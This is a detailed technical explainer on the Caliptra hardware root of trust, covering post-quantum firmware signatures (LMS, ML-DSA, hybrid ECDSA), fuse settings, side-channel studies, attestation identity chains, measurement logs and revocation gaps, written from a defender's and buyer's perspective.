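Caliptra 1.0 could check ECDSA signatures for this controller on request, and version 1.1 added LMS signatures. Version 1.2 introduced the SoC manifest, which a vendor can use as the controller's only check on the other firmware or as an additional approval alongside the controller's own signature checks. In both cases, the controller sends Caliptra the manifest and requests authorization for each image. Caliptra replies that the image is authorized, that it isn't authorized, or that its hash doesn't match. Caliptra also records the hash for attestation unless the controller tells it to skip this step.

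The controller can ignore the reply, and Caliptra 1.x can't stop it. Passive mode in 2.x works the same way.

Suppose that someone has altered the firmware for an accelerator's power controller:

| | Passive mode without a manifest | Passive mode with a manifest | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Caliptra does | Records the hash | Reports a mismatch | Leaves the go bit off |
| What decides whether the image runs | The vendor's boot code | The vendor's boot code | Circuits that the chip maker connects to the go bit |

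Measurement still has some value when nothing blocks the image. A cloud company that checks attestation can spot the unfamiliar hash and keep customers' work and secrets off the machine. If boot code sends a false hash, the record also contains the hash of that boot code, because an earlier stage measured it before starting it. The record won't expose an attacker who uses a bug to take over genuine boot code after it was measured.

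Measurement doesn't stop an operator who doesn't care what the report contains from running the altered firmware. The chip works normally, and the only consequence is that other parties may refuse to deal with it.

Security also depends on what the boot code does when a check fails. In QEMU, an open-source computer emulator, the boot code for ASPEED's AST2700 server management chip first tries to boot from the Caliptra manifest and falls back to an older image format if that fails. This code is written for an emulated chip, so the real one may behave differently. If a real product used the same policy, an attacker could corrupt the manifest to force the fallback, so the older format would need signature checks at least as strict as the manifest's.

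## Post-quantum signatures

All the checks described so far, for both Caliptra's own firmware and the rest of the chip, rely on signatures. A large quantum computer could break one of the signature schemes, ECDSA, so Caliptra pairs it with LMS or ML-DSA, which should resist such an attack.

### Why firmware keys need protection early

An ECDSA private key is a large number *d*. The public key is the point *Q* = *dG* on an elliptic curve, where *G* is a fixed public point. On P-384, the curve Caliptra uses, an ordinary computer would need around 2<sup>192</sup> steps to find *d* from *Q*. Shor's algorithm, which runs only on a quantum computer, needs vastly fewer. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*, today's quantum computers are still far from capable of such an attack, but cloud companies should start moving to new schemes anyway.

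Every firmware image contains the ECDSA public keys that the vendor and the owner are using. Someone with a large quantum computer could calculate both private keys from one published image and sign altered firmware with them, so requiring two signers wouldn't help.

Key descriptors in Caliptra 2.x contain 384-bit hashes of the vendor's spare keys, whereas every 1.x image contained the keys themselves. Even a quantum computer can't feasibly reverse such a hash, so a spare key stays safe until the vendor publishes an image that uses it.

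Caliptra's boot ROM can't switch signature schemes, and the hash in its fuses ties the chip to keys that the vendor generated before manufacture. Software such as a web browser can wait and switch with an update, because attackers can't exploit a signature scheme until they can forge signatures, whereas they can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. A processor bought in 2027 might still be running in 2034, or later if somebody refurbishes the server. The fused hash would still be sound by then, but the ECDSA keys behind it might not be. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in its December 2026 guidance that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

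### What the US government asks for

The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) lists the algorithms the agency accepts for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. Other federal agencies have a separate deadline, which a 2022 presidential memorandum set at 2035 and an executive order this year moved to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

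| Date | Whom it affects | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | National security systems | Use of LMS, as the CHIPS Alliance summarizes CNSA 2.0 |
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms become mandatory |
| 2029 | Google | Its internal target for finishing the move |
| 2030 | Federal agencies | Deadline for completing the move |

This autumn, NSA (2026) announced new measures for national security systems, in line with Executive Order 14412. In December, NSA (2026) told the systems' owners, operators and vendors to speed up immediately. According to Otto, NSA's guidance is for them to list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they can't patch.

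These rules don't bind private cloud companies. But chip makers usually sell the same processor to government and commercial buyers, so the 2027 date is likely to affect the chips commercial buyers get too.

A chip with Caliptra 1.x can meet the firmware-signing part of this guidance only if its vendor turned LMS on. A fuse setting determines whether 1.x uses ECDSA alone or ECDSA with LMS. The CHIPS Alliance's 1.0 ROM specification is somewhat unclear about whether the fused hash includes the LMS keys when LMS is off. If the hash omits them, a vendor that shipped a chip with ECDSA alone couldn't add LMS later, because the hash would no longer match.

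### LMS: one-time keys in a tree

Leighton-Micali signatures (LMS) require only a hash function. Caliptra uses SHA-256 truncated to 192 bits, following CNSA 2.0. Truncating the hash shortens each signature from 2,668 bytes to 1,620.

LMS starts from a key that can sign only one message. With Caliptra's settings, it works like this:

1. The signer picks 51 random secrets of 24 bytes each.
2. It hashes each secret 15 times in a row. This gives 51 chains, each with positions 0 to 15. A hash of all the values at position 15 is the one-time public key.
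3. To sign, it hashes the message to 192 bits and writes the result as 48 digits, each from 0 to 15. It adds three checksum digits, which makes 51.
4. For each chain, it publishes the value at the position that the digit gives. For a digit of 5, it publishes the value at position 5.
5. The verifier hashes each value the remaining number of times, 10 in this example, and checks that the results lead to the public key.

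Anyone can move forward along a chain by hashing, but not backward, so a forger who sees the value at position 5 can produce positions 6 to 15 but not 0 to 4. The checksum prevents forgers from using these forward moves to sign a different message. It is the sum of 15 − *d* over the 48 message digits *d*, so raising a message digit lowers the checksum. A forger who raises some message digits has to lower at least one checksum digit, which would require moving backward along a chain.

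A vendor needs to sign more than once, so LMS joins many one-time keys in a tree. The signer hashes each one-time public key to make a leaf, then hashes neighboring leaves in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. A tree of height 15 has 2<sup>15</sup> leaves, so each LMS key is limited to 32,768 signatures. The 48-byte LMS public key consists of the root, an identifier, and two type codes.

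A signature needs to show that its one-time key belongs to the tree. It therefore includes the neighboring hash at each of the 15 levels, which lets the verifier recalculate the root:

```
leaf number                4 bytes
one-time signature     1,252 bytes   (51 × 24, plus 28 for a random value and type code)
tree type                  4 bytes
path to the root         360 bytes   (15 × 24)
total                  1,620 bytes
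```

The CHIPS Alliance chose a tree height of 15 to balance the number of signatures a key can make against their size. Another level would add only 24 bytes to each signature but double the work of creating the key, because the signer has to calculate every leaf. Creating a key at height 15 already takes about 25 million hashes.

### What LMS demands of the signer

The danger of LMS is that a signer might use the same leaf twice. If two signatures from the same one-time key reveal positions 5 and 3 in a chain, a forger can compute every position from 3 upward in that chain. The forger has a similar advantage in the other chains, including the checksum chains, and can search for a malicious message whose 51 digits all correspond to positions they can compute. The signature contains a random value that feeds into the message hash. The forger can choose this value freely, and so can try the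 same malicious firmware any number of times. Ordinary computers could probably complete this search, and each further signature from the same leaf makes it shorter.

The signer has to keep a count of used leaves and never let it go backward. It should record a leaf as used before it releases the signature, so that a crash wastes a leaf instead of repeating one. Restoring a signing server from last week's backup also restores last week's count, so the server can reuse leaves. Two servers with copies of the same key will also use the same leaves unless the leaves are divided between them.

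Because the vendor has 32 trees, it can keep each one in a single hardware security module without copying the private key for backup. If a module fails, the vendor loses one tree and switches to another.

The owner has only one tree under the 2.0 specification. An owner that wants to sign in two places has to split the leaf numbers between them in advance. If its only signing device fails, the owner has to install a new owner key hash, which requires a cold boot. The CHIPS Alliance suggests using ownership transfer to move through several trees.

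One signature covers the whole fleet because the signed header contains nothing specific to one chip. At one signature a day, a tree's 32,768 signatures would last almost 90 years. But a build system that signed 100 test images a day would use them up in 11 months, so test builds should have their own keys.

### How ML-DSA differs

ML-DSA is a signature scheme built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key includes a matrix *A* and a vector *t* with

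*t* = *A s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are secret vectors with small entries. Without *s*<sub>2</sub>, anyone could solve for *s*<sub>1</sub> with school algebra. The small errors that *s*<sub>2</sub> adds make the problem hard, and researchers call it the module learning-with-errors problem. The entries of *A* are polynomials instead of plain numbers, which keeps the keys short but also gives the lattice extra structure.

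Leaving out some compression steps, signing and verifying go as follows:

1. The signer picks a fresh random vector *y* and calculates *w* = *A y*.
2. It hashes the message with the leading digits of *w* to get a challenge *c*.
3. It calculates *z* = *y* + *c s*<sub>1</sub>. If this *z* could give away information about the secret, it starts again with a new *y*. Otherwise, *c* and *z* make up the signature.
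4. The verifier calculates *A z* − *c t*, which equals *w* − *c s*<sub>2</sub>. The last term is tiny, so the leading digits match those of *w*. The verifier hashes them with the message and checks that the result is *c*.

Caliptra uses ML-DSA-87, which takes its number from the matrix's 8 rows and 7 columns. It is the version for NIST's highest security category, which CNSA 2.0 requires. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

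| | ECDSA P-384 | LMS | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 96 bytes | 48 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 1,620 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Signatures per key | No practical limit | 32,768 | No practical limit |
| Signer must track used keys | No | Yes | No |
| What an attacker must solve | Elliptic-curve logarithms | Reversing a hash function | Structured lattice problems |
| Resists quantum computers | No | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
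| In Caliptra since | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Caliptra supported LMS first partly because NIST did not publish the final ML-DSA standard until August 2024, five months after the Caliptra 1.0 specification appeared. According to conference slides from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra 1.0 handled LMS in firmware, a later 1.x release added acceleration for it, and 2.0 added ML-DSA-87.

In Caliptra 2.x, an image is the same size whether the vendor picks LMS or ML-DSA, because the CHIPS Alliance uses one layout for both, with fields big enough for ML-DSA. An LMS signature leaves 3,008 bytes of its field unused and an LMS public key leaves 2,544, for a total of about 11 kilobytes of padding across the vendor and the owner.

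### The fuse that selects the scheme

In the ROM documentation for both Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1, bit 0 of the two fuse bits selects ML-DSA and bit 1 selects LMS. In subsystem mode, the control unit's ROM passes on the bits from the vendor hash slot it selected.

The vendor effectively chooses between ML-DSA and LMS when it generates the keys for a hash, even though the specification allows these bits to be burned after manufacture. The vendor hash covers both key descriptors, so a hash burned for a set of ML-DSA keys wouldn't match any LMS image if the vendor later selected LMS.

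The control unit's documentation describes a slightly different encoding. It stores each of the two bits in three fuses, and its example for LMS has all six burned, according to the CHIPS Alliance. If ML-DSA burns only three of those fuses, an attacker who could burn fuses might change an ML-DSA slot into an LMS slot. Forged firmware would still fail the hash check, but the change could stop the chip from booting with that slot.

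### The hybrid rule

Caliptra requires the vendor and the owner to each sign with both ECDSA and a quantum-resistant scheme, an approach known as hybrid verification. The 2.1 ROM checks the vendor's ECDSA signature first, then the vendor's LMS or ML-DSA signature only if the first is valid. It then does the same for the owner.

Caliptra keeps ECDSA partly for regulatory reasons. According to the CHIPS Alliance, existing government and industry rules still call for conventional schemes, so designers can't remove them while the new ones come in. ECDSA has also had decades of scrutiny, which would help if somebody found a weakness in a newer scheme.

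The table shows whether an attacker could produce the signatures for a forged image, assuming the attack works against both the vendor's and the owner's keys.

| What the attacker can do | ECDSA alone (a 1.x option) | ECDSA and ML-DSA | ECDSA and LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break ECDSA with a quantum computer | Yes | No | No |
| Break ML-DSA with an ordinary computer | No | No | No |
| Break both ECDSA and ML-DSA with a quantum computer | Yes | Yes | No |
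| Exploit reused LMS one-time keys | No | No | No |
| Exploit reused LMS one-time keys and break ECDSA | Yes | No | Yes |

The fourth row shows that ECDSA still protects the chip if a signer makes a mistake with LMS today, a benefit unrelated to quantum computers.

Hybrid verification also prevents the vendor from retiring a whole scheme. If a quantum computer broke ECDSA in 2033, revoking the current ECDSA key would gain almost nothing, because the attacker could calculate the next private key from the first image that used it. The vendor couldn't revoke all four ECDSA keys, because the chip needs a usable key for each scheme. The vendor would have to keep signing with ECDSA but rely on the other signature for protection. Only the remaining ML-DSA or LMS keys would then be useful as spares.

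Caliptra 2.x appears to no longer accept ECDSA alone. The ROM specification for 2.1 defines just two image types, ECDSA with ML-DSA and ECDSA with LMS. The main 2.0 specification still calls the quantum-resistant signatures an "option", and its certificate format still mentions the fuse that turned LMS on in 1.x, but these are probably leftovers. The documents are less clear about what the ROM does on a finished chip where neither selection bit has been burned, so a buyer who needs to rule out ECDSA alone should test that case.

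### The Adams Bridge accelerator

ML-DSA involves a lot of polynomial arithmetic, which would be slow on Caliptra's small processor. Caliptra 2.0 therefore includes Adams Bridge, a hardware accelerator that Microsoft engineers designed. Caliptra 2.1 also uses it for ML-KEM, a lattice scheme for exchanging keys.

Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026), in *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, report its performance in a 5-nanometer process at 600 MHz:

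| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| ML-DSA key generation | 26 microseconds |
| ML-DSA signing | 61 microseconds |
| ML-DSA verification | 31 microseconds |
| ML-KEM, its three steps | 11, 14 and 20 microseconds |

During a cold boot, Caliptra must verify two ML-DSA signatures on its own firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner. The two verifications would take about 62 microseconds at that speed, or 93 at the 400 MHz that Caliptra's specification assumes. Either time is negligible compared with a startup time of just under 200 milliseconds.

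The added silicon area is more noticeable. The accelerator, including its protections and both algorithms, takes up 0.11 square millimeters at 5 nanometers, according to the CHIPS Alliance. That is more than 40% of the quarter of a square millimeter that the 2.0 specification gives for Caliptra, although the two figures may be for different processes. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues found Adams Bridge 27% better for ML-DSA than earlier designs on a combined measure of area and speed.

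The designers also tested whether the accelerator leaks secrets through its power use. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, so an attacker who records it may be able to work out a key. This is a side-channel attack, and each recording is called a trace. Their defenses include splitting secret values into random parts and shuffling the order of calculations. With up to one million traces, they found no first-order leakage in the critical parts of the circuit. First-order leakage shows up at single moments in the traces, so this test doesn't rule out attacks that combine several moments.

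### The 2025 side-channel study

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked Caliptra's ML-DSA hardware and showed that 10,000 power traces were enough to extract its secret keys. An attacker with such a key could forge signatures on certificates, which would undermine the chip's proof of identity.

The attack puts at risk the chip's own ML-DSA signing keys, which Caliptra 2.x uses for its device certificates. Each chip has different keys, so an attacker would have to measure every chip they wanted to impersonate. The attack doesn't help anyone forge firmware, because the private keys that sign firmware never enter the chip.

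The risk to those keys is still serious. In the 2.0 specification, the CHIPS Alliance emphasizes preventing anyone from extracting secrets without destroying the chip, because a supply-chain attacker with plenty of time could otherwise copy an identity unnoticed. It also expects extraction to be harder in practice, because Caliptra takes up a tiny part of a large processor whose other circuits create electrical noise.

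The 2026 leakage test used 100 times as many traces as the attack needed, which suggests that the newer design is much better protected. But a leakage test and a real attack measure different things. A chip maker may also have used an earlier version of the accelerator, so a buyer that relies on the chip's certificates should ask which version its chips contain.

### The 2026 lattice results

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that one of its Claude models had found. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

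Quasi-polynomial means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but far more slowly than an exponential. A typical example is *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>. For *n* = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2, this is 2<sup>100</sup> steps, while the exponential 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 2<sup>1024</sup>. This example doesn't give the new algorithm's exact cost, but it shows why the result matters even though 2<sup>100</sup> steps would still be out of reach.

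The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its November 2026 *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break ML-DSA or ML-KEM. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST reached a similar view in its December 2026 *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, saying it remains confident in its standards. Anthropic was a little more cautious, describing no practical break but saying it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, as Otto reported.

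Otto connects the NSA's call for speed to these papers. According to The Record's December 2026 article *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre disagrees and says that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use prompted the American warning. US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from those discoveries. If the British account is right, both the older schemes and the newer lattice schemes came into question in the same week.

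### Keeping two unrelated schemes

The hybrid rule works best when a single advance can't break both ECDSA and ML-DSA. If someone found a way to break ML-DSA with ordinary computers, or a bug in the ROM's ML-DSA code, ECDSA would still protect the chip. But the November algorithm, which has made an attack on ML-DSA more plausible, needs a quantum computer. A machine large enough to run it against ML-DSA could almost certainly break P-384 ECDSA with Shor's algorithm too, so ECDSA is no backup against that attack.

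LMS doesn't depend on lattices or elliptic curves, so the new algorithm doesn't help an attacker break it. A vendor that is more concerned about attacks on lattices than about keeping track of its used one-time keys has a good reason to choose LMS for firmware. Using ML-DSA and LMS together would address both concerns, but Caliptra doesn't support it. The image format allows only one quantum-resistant signature from each party, and the ROM can't be updated to accept a new format.

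In subsystem mode, a vendor can prepare for improved lattice attacks by filling hash slot 0 with ECDSA and ML-DSA keys and hash slot 1 with ECDSA and LMS keys. The chips would start on ML-DSA, which is easier for the signer. If lattice attacks improved, the vendor would sign a release with its LMS keys and move the fleet to slot 1, using the same procedure as for stolen keys. The owner would also need an LMS key and a new owner key hash, because both parties' signatures have to match the image type. This preparation takes little effort, but the vendor has to do it early, ideally before the chips leave the factory.

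A passive chip has only one vendor hash, so it cannot switch to another signature scheme. If its vendor chose ML-DSA and a quantum computer later broke ML-DSA, the owner could only replace the hardware or rely on other checks around the chip.

Caliptra 2.x signs its certificates with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, whichever scheme the fuses select for firmware, so changing the firmware scheme wouldn't protect the chip's identity.

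## How an outsider can check which keys a chip uses

A chip's buyer, a cloud customer or an auditor usually can't read the chip's fuses, but they can ask Caliptra for an attestation, a signed report of the firmware the chip is running and the keys used to approve it. The signature is useful only if the verifier, the person or software checking the report, can trace it to a genuine chip. Caliptra therefore builds a chain of identities in which each one certifies the next.

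### From a secret in the fuses to a signed report

Each chip holds a device secret, a random 512-bit number that the vendor burns into the chip's fuses in encrypted form. At a cold boot, Caliptra decrypts the secret, calculates the first identity from it and erases the working copy. An identity is a secret value plus the keys that Caliptra derives from it.

| Identity | What its keys depend on | Who certifies it | When the certificate ends |
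|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity (IDevID) | The device secret | The vendor | December 31, 9999 |
| Owner identity (LDevID) | The manufacturer identity and random data that the owner can burn into fuses | The manufacturer identity | December 31, 9999 |
| First Mutable Code identity | The owner identity and the ROM's measurements | The owner identity | On the date in the firmware header |
| Runtime identity | The First Mutable Code identity and the hash of the runtime firmware | The First Mutable Code identity | On the date in the firmware header |
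| Reporting key | The runtime identity and measurements of the rest of the chip | The runtime identity | On the date in the firmware header |

In the CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for 2.1, the first three secrets come from these steps:

```
manufacturer secret = KDF(device secret, "idevid_cdi")
owner secret        = HMAC(HMAC(manufacturer secret, "ldevid_cdi"), owner's random data)
First Mutable Code
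secret              = KDF(owner secret, "alias_fmc_cdi", ROM's measurements)
```

Each secret feeds into the next, so a change at one stage changes every later key. A chip that boots different First Mutable Code gets different keys for that code, and old firmware can't sign as if it were new firmware.

The ROM also deletes the manufacturer identity's private keys after they sign the owner identity's certificate, and the owner identity's private keys after they certify First Mutable Code. Attackers who take over the runtime firmware therefore can't issue themselves a certificate with a different firmware hash. They can misuse the keys available to that firmware, but the certificates still identify the vulnerable release, so a verifier can reject it.

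If a chip turns attestation off, Caliptra replaces its current secret with zeros and derives a new signing key from them. Signatures made with that key don't trace back to the vendor, so the report fails the verifier's check.

### What the ROM measures before it certifies firmware

The ROM accepts or rejects an image first. It then records the conditions under which it accepted the image, and only afterwards certifies First Mutable Code. Version 2.1 measures these values:

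| Measured value | What a verifier can work out |
|---|---|
| Life-cycle state | Whether the vendor has finished setting up the chip |
| Debug state | Whether the chip's debugging port is open |
| Version check setting | Whether the vendor has turned off the check on old firmware |
| Vendor slot numbers, ECDSA and quantum-resistant | Which vendor keys signed the firmware |
| Quantum-resistant scheme | ML-DSA or LMS |
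| Firmware's SVN | How recent the firmware's security fixes are |
| Minimum SVN in the fuses | The oldest firmware the chip accepts (0 if the check is off) |
| Owner key flag | Whether the chip held an owner key hash |
| Vendor's keys | Whose chip it is |
| Owner's keys | Who approved the firmware for this machine |
| Hash of First Mutable Code | Exactly which code the ROM started |

The CHIPS Alliance's 2.0 specification lists the vendor key hash, while the 2.1 ROM specification refers to the vendor public keys that verified the image. If the chip measures the fused hash, a verifier can identify the whole set of vendor keys, including the spares.

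The ROM puts the measurements into registers by hashing:

```
new register value = SHA-384(old register value, measurement)
```

Software can add to such a register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The ROM records its measurements in two registers. It clears one at every cold boot and hitless update, so that register describes the current state. The other accumulates all measurements since the last cold boot.

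A verifier needs Caliptra's log to find the slot numbers, because the signed register value is a 48-byte hash. The log lists the individual measurements, so the verifier can repeat the hashing and compare the result with the register value. The certificate for First Mutable Code shows the SVNs and an open debugging port in readable form, but includes the slot numbers only inside a hash. A verifier that already knows the other values in that hash could find the slot numbers by trying all 16 combinations of the four ECDSA slots and four ML-DSA slots.

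The verifier can use the slot numbers to look up the vendor's keys in the descriptors that come with every firmware image. These keys have been the same since the last cold boot, because a hitless update can't change them.

Caliptra can also sign all 32 of its measurement registers directly. It hashes the register values with a 32-byte nonce from the verifier and signs the result with First Mutable Code's key. Version 2.0 can sign this report with ECDSA or ML-DSA, but its separate reporting key supports only ECDSA. Version 2.1 adds an ML-DSA reporting key.

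### The revocation masks are missing

The measurements include the vendor slots that the chip used but not the revocation masks. A verifier therefore knows which keys approved the running firmware, but not which other keys the chip would accept at its next cold boot.

In the earlier example of the stolen key, burning the fuse that disables slot 0 doesn't change Caliptra's measurements, even after the next cold boot. An auditor comparing reports from a chip with that fuse burned and one without couldn't tell which still accepted the stolen vendor keys.

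A verifier can tell which old firmware versions the chip would refuse, because the report includes the minimum security version number (SVN) as well as the SVN of the running firmware.

An outsider can check less in subsystem mode. The ROM measures the vendor keys for the hash slot in use, but it records no measurement of the other 15 hash slots or the marks that invalidate them.

The published commands don't fill the gap:

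- **Firmware information.** Caliptra's FW_INFO command returns the current and minimum SVN, hashes of the ROM and firmware, the owner key hash and the hash of the SoC manifest. In the CHIPS Alliance's description of the 2.0 runtime firmware, the reply has no masks and no vendor slot numbers. The 2.1 release leaves the command unchanged.
- **Device information.** CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* covers requests that outsiders can send to a chip in subsystem mode. One command returns device information, but the only item the standard defines is the chip's identifier. A vendor could add the masks as another item, although the reply format has no field for a signature.
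- **Registers.** Caliptra's registers hold a copy of the masks, but the CHIPS Alliance's fuse reference doesn't specify whether other software on the chip can read it. If it can, an outsider would still have to trust that software to pass on the right value.

There seems to be no standard way for an outsider to get a signed copy of the masks. A vendor could provide one with little work, because the control unit's ROM already reads the masks. The ROM could send Caliptra a hash of the masks and the invalid marks as one of its early measurements, and that hash would appear in the signed report. The verifier would then have to trust the control unit's ROM, which the chip maker can modify before manufacture.

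Without such a measurement, a verifier can look for indirect evidence. For example, the vendor may publish the source code of the firmware that revokes slot 0. If that firmware burns the revocation bit whenever it finds it unburned, and stops if the burn fails, then a report showing that the firmware is running normally is good evidence that slot 0 has been revoked. This evidence depends on the published source matching the measured hash.

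An owner that kept an old image signed with the vendor's slot 0 keys can also test it with Caliptra's FIRMWARE_VERIFY command, which checks an image without starting it. If the image passes, the chip still accepts slot 0. A failure is harder to interpret, because the image's SVN might be too low or the command might apply the rules for hitless updates. Trying to cold boot the image on a test machine would be more conclusive, as long as its SVN is high enough.

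### A bad version between two good ones

Hitless updates, which replace firmware without a restart, create another problem for verifiers. If a machine has been running for months, its current firmware may be fine, but a vulnerable version that ran since the last restart could have left something behind in memory.

The CHIPS Alliance's example has three versions of Caliptra's firmware. A and C are presumably good, and B is known to be bad. One chip boots A, updates to B, and then updates to C. Another boots A and updates directly to C. To simplify the hashing, the table treats each version as one measurement. H stands for SHA-384.

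| | Chip that ran A, B and C | Chip that ran A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Version at cold boot | A | A |
| Version running now | C | C |
| Current register | H(0, C) | H(0, C) |
| Cumulative register | H(H(H(0, A), B), C) | H(H(0, A), C) |

A report with only the boot version and the current version would be identical for both chips. The cumulative register differs, and the verifier can use it as follows:

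1. It sends a nonce and receives the certificates, the log and a signature over the nonce.
2. It checks that the chip's identity traces back to a vendor or owner that it trusts.
3. It compares the measurements in First Mutable Code's certificate with known good values.
4. It checks the runtime firmware's certificate and rejects the report if B is running now.
5. If A or C is running, it can trust that firmware to have copied the cumulative register correctly into the reporting key's certificate.
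6. It replays the log. If the result matches the register, the log is complete and in the right order, and the verifier looks for B.
7. It checks the signature over the nonce. Caliptra lets the reporting key sign only while the measurements in its certificate match the chip's state, so a valid signature shows that the report is current.

B can't hide its presence, because First Mutable Code adds B's hash to the cumulative register before B starts. B can't remove that hash or change how A and C later report it. Anyone can edit the log, but if B were deleted from it, replaying the log would give a value that doesn't match the register.

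However, Caliptra keeps the measurements of other parts of the chip in ordinary memory, where B could have altered them. A verifier that finds B in the log should distrust those measurements too. A cold boot clears them, but it also clears the cumulative register, so the report no longer shows that B ever ran. If B leaked a secret or changed data on a disk before the restart, the new report won't show it. An operator that wants a longer history has to collect reports regularly and keep them.

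Caliptra's internal log doesn't survive a hitless update, so the operator needs to save a copy before each one. If a copy is missing, a verifier that knows every image the owner has signed could try the possible sequences until one matches the register.

Other firmware on the chip gets a similar history. Caliptra counts how often each component restarts and adds the component's current hash to the history each time. If a component boots version A, restarts once, updates to B, and then restarts twice, the log needs only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, plus the final count of 4. The verifier can reconstruct the sequence A, A, B, B, B from these.

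The history also affects the reporting key, so a chip that went from A to B to C has a different key from one that booted straight into C. If a separate security chip releases a stored secret only to the key of the chip that went through A and B, the secret becomes inaccessible after a power cycle, when the chip boots straight into C. For updates to other firmware on the chip, Caliptra can predict the next boot's key, and the operator can store the secret again under that key beforehand. Caliptra can't predict the key for a different version of its own firmware, so the operator has to install that version as a hitless update first.

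### Renewing and revoking identities

The manufacturer identity lasts as long as the chip. Its certificate expires in the year 9999, and the vendor can't issue the chip a new identity because the device secret is stored in fuses.

Anyone who obtains the device secret before the chip reaches its owner could derive the manufacturer identity and forge every certificate below it. The encryption on the fuses gives limited protection, because all chips of the same design share the decryption key. The CHIPS Alliance expects that an attacker could extract such a shared key by destroying one chip.

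The owner defends against this by burning its random data into the fuses. The next reset then produces a new owner identity, which an attacker with only the device secret can't calculate. The owner records the new identity when it installs the machine and accepts only that one from then on. If the owner kept accepting any owner identity that the manufacturer identity had signed, the attacker could sign a false one.

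An attacker who has the device secret could answer in the chip's place during the first registration, so the owner needs evidence besides the manufacturer's certificate, such as a direct connection to the machine. The defense also fails if somebody reads the fuses after the owner has burned data into them, for example while the chip is away for repair.

Owners can renew a chip's identity only a few times because the space for doing so is limited. The 2.0 specification describes that space as four eight-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another, while the 2.1 ROM has four separate sections. A buyer of a used server may find the space already full, in which case the chip's identity still works but the buyer can't renew it.

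In subsystem mode, the command for burning this data is optional. The requester first gets a 32-byte nonce from the chip, then proves it knows a shared key by returning an HMAC over the nonce and the chosen section. Without this step, anyone who could reach the chip could use up the remaining space.

The identities for First Mutable Code and the runtime firmware are easier to renew, because each new release automatically gets new keys. The old certificates remain valid until the expiry dates in the firmware header, so verifiers still have to reject vulnerable releases by their hash or SVN.

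Certificate revocation happens outside the chip. The CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 draft relies on the usual methods, including revocation lists, which are published lists of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. The 2.0 specification also recommends that vendors run an online service where verifiers can check a manufacturer certificate. A chip with a revoked certificate still boots and signs reports, and a verifier that doesn't check for revocation will accept them.

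Caliptra has no general service for revoking owner identities. An owner can keep a list of the identities it accepts and delete one when a machine leaves its fleet. It can also revoke a certificate authority higher up the chain, but that affects every chip under that authority. An owner that wants finer control can run its own authority and certify each chip's key itself. In subsystem mode, the chip can support this with an optional command that exports a signed certificate request.

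The command in the 2.1 ROM that wipes the owner's random data can also overwrite the device secret, which is useful when an owner scraps a chip. The chip can then no longer produce the keys in its manufacturer certificate. Overwriting the secret doesn't help if an attacker already has a copy, so the vendor should also revoke the certificate.

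## What Caliptra leaves to the chip maker

A Caliptra report describes the fuse values and settings that Caliptra received, so a verifier has to trust that the chip delivered them correctly, which is the chip maker's responsibility. The project publishes Caliptra's logic and firmware, but each maker builds them into its chips in its own way.

In the 2.0 specification, the CHIPS Alliance leaves these matters to the maker:

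- the foundry's own components (the foundry is the factory that makes the silicon)
- defenses in the physical layout
- analog circuits, which usually include the fuse memory
- testing and setup after manufacture
- certification

The specification also doesn't settle who may burn a fuse once the chip is in use, and for the keys this omission matters more than the others.

### Who may burn a fuse in the field

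A chip has to allow some fuse burning after it leaves the factory, because a vendor can't know in advance which key will leak. But anyone who could burn fuses freely could ruin the chip.

| Fuses | Who has a reason to burn them | What a hostile burn could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor revocation masks | Vendor | Disable good keys, perhaps all of them |
| Minimum security version numbers (SVNs) | Vendor or owner | Block genuine firmware |
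| Owner's random data | Owner | Change the chip's owner identity and use up the space for later changes |
| Ownership transfer count | Owner | Invalidate a locked chip's ownership record |

The CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to authorize these burns so that nobody can use them to disable a chip. But it calls the design of that authorization "outside the scope of this specification", so the maker chooses whose permission is needed and whether a request can arrive over a network. For the owner's random data, the Alliance says the chip should mix a value from outside with output from its own random number generator, and the owner should run the procedure in a controlled environment.

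In subsystem mode, the CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* has the newly installed firmware burn the revocation bit. The firmware acts on the key it booted with and the current state of the fuses, neither of which shows whether the old key was stolen. People at the vendor make that judgment before they sign the release, and the owner accepts it by signing too. The fuses would look the same whether the vendor retired the key for commercial reasons or because of a theft, and the guide describes no separate revocation order that an auditor could inspect.

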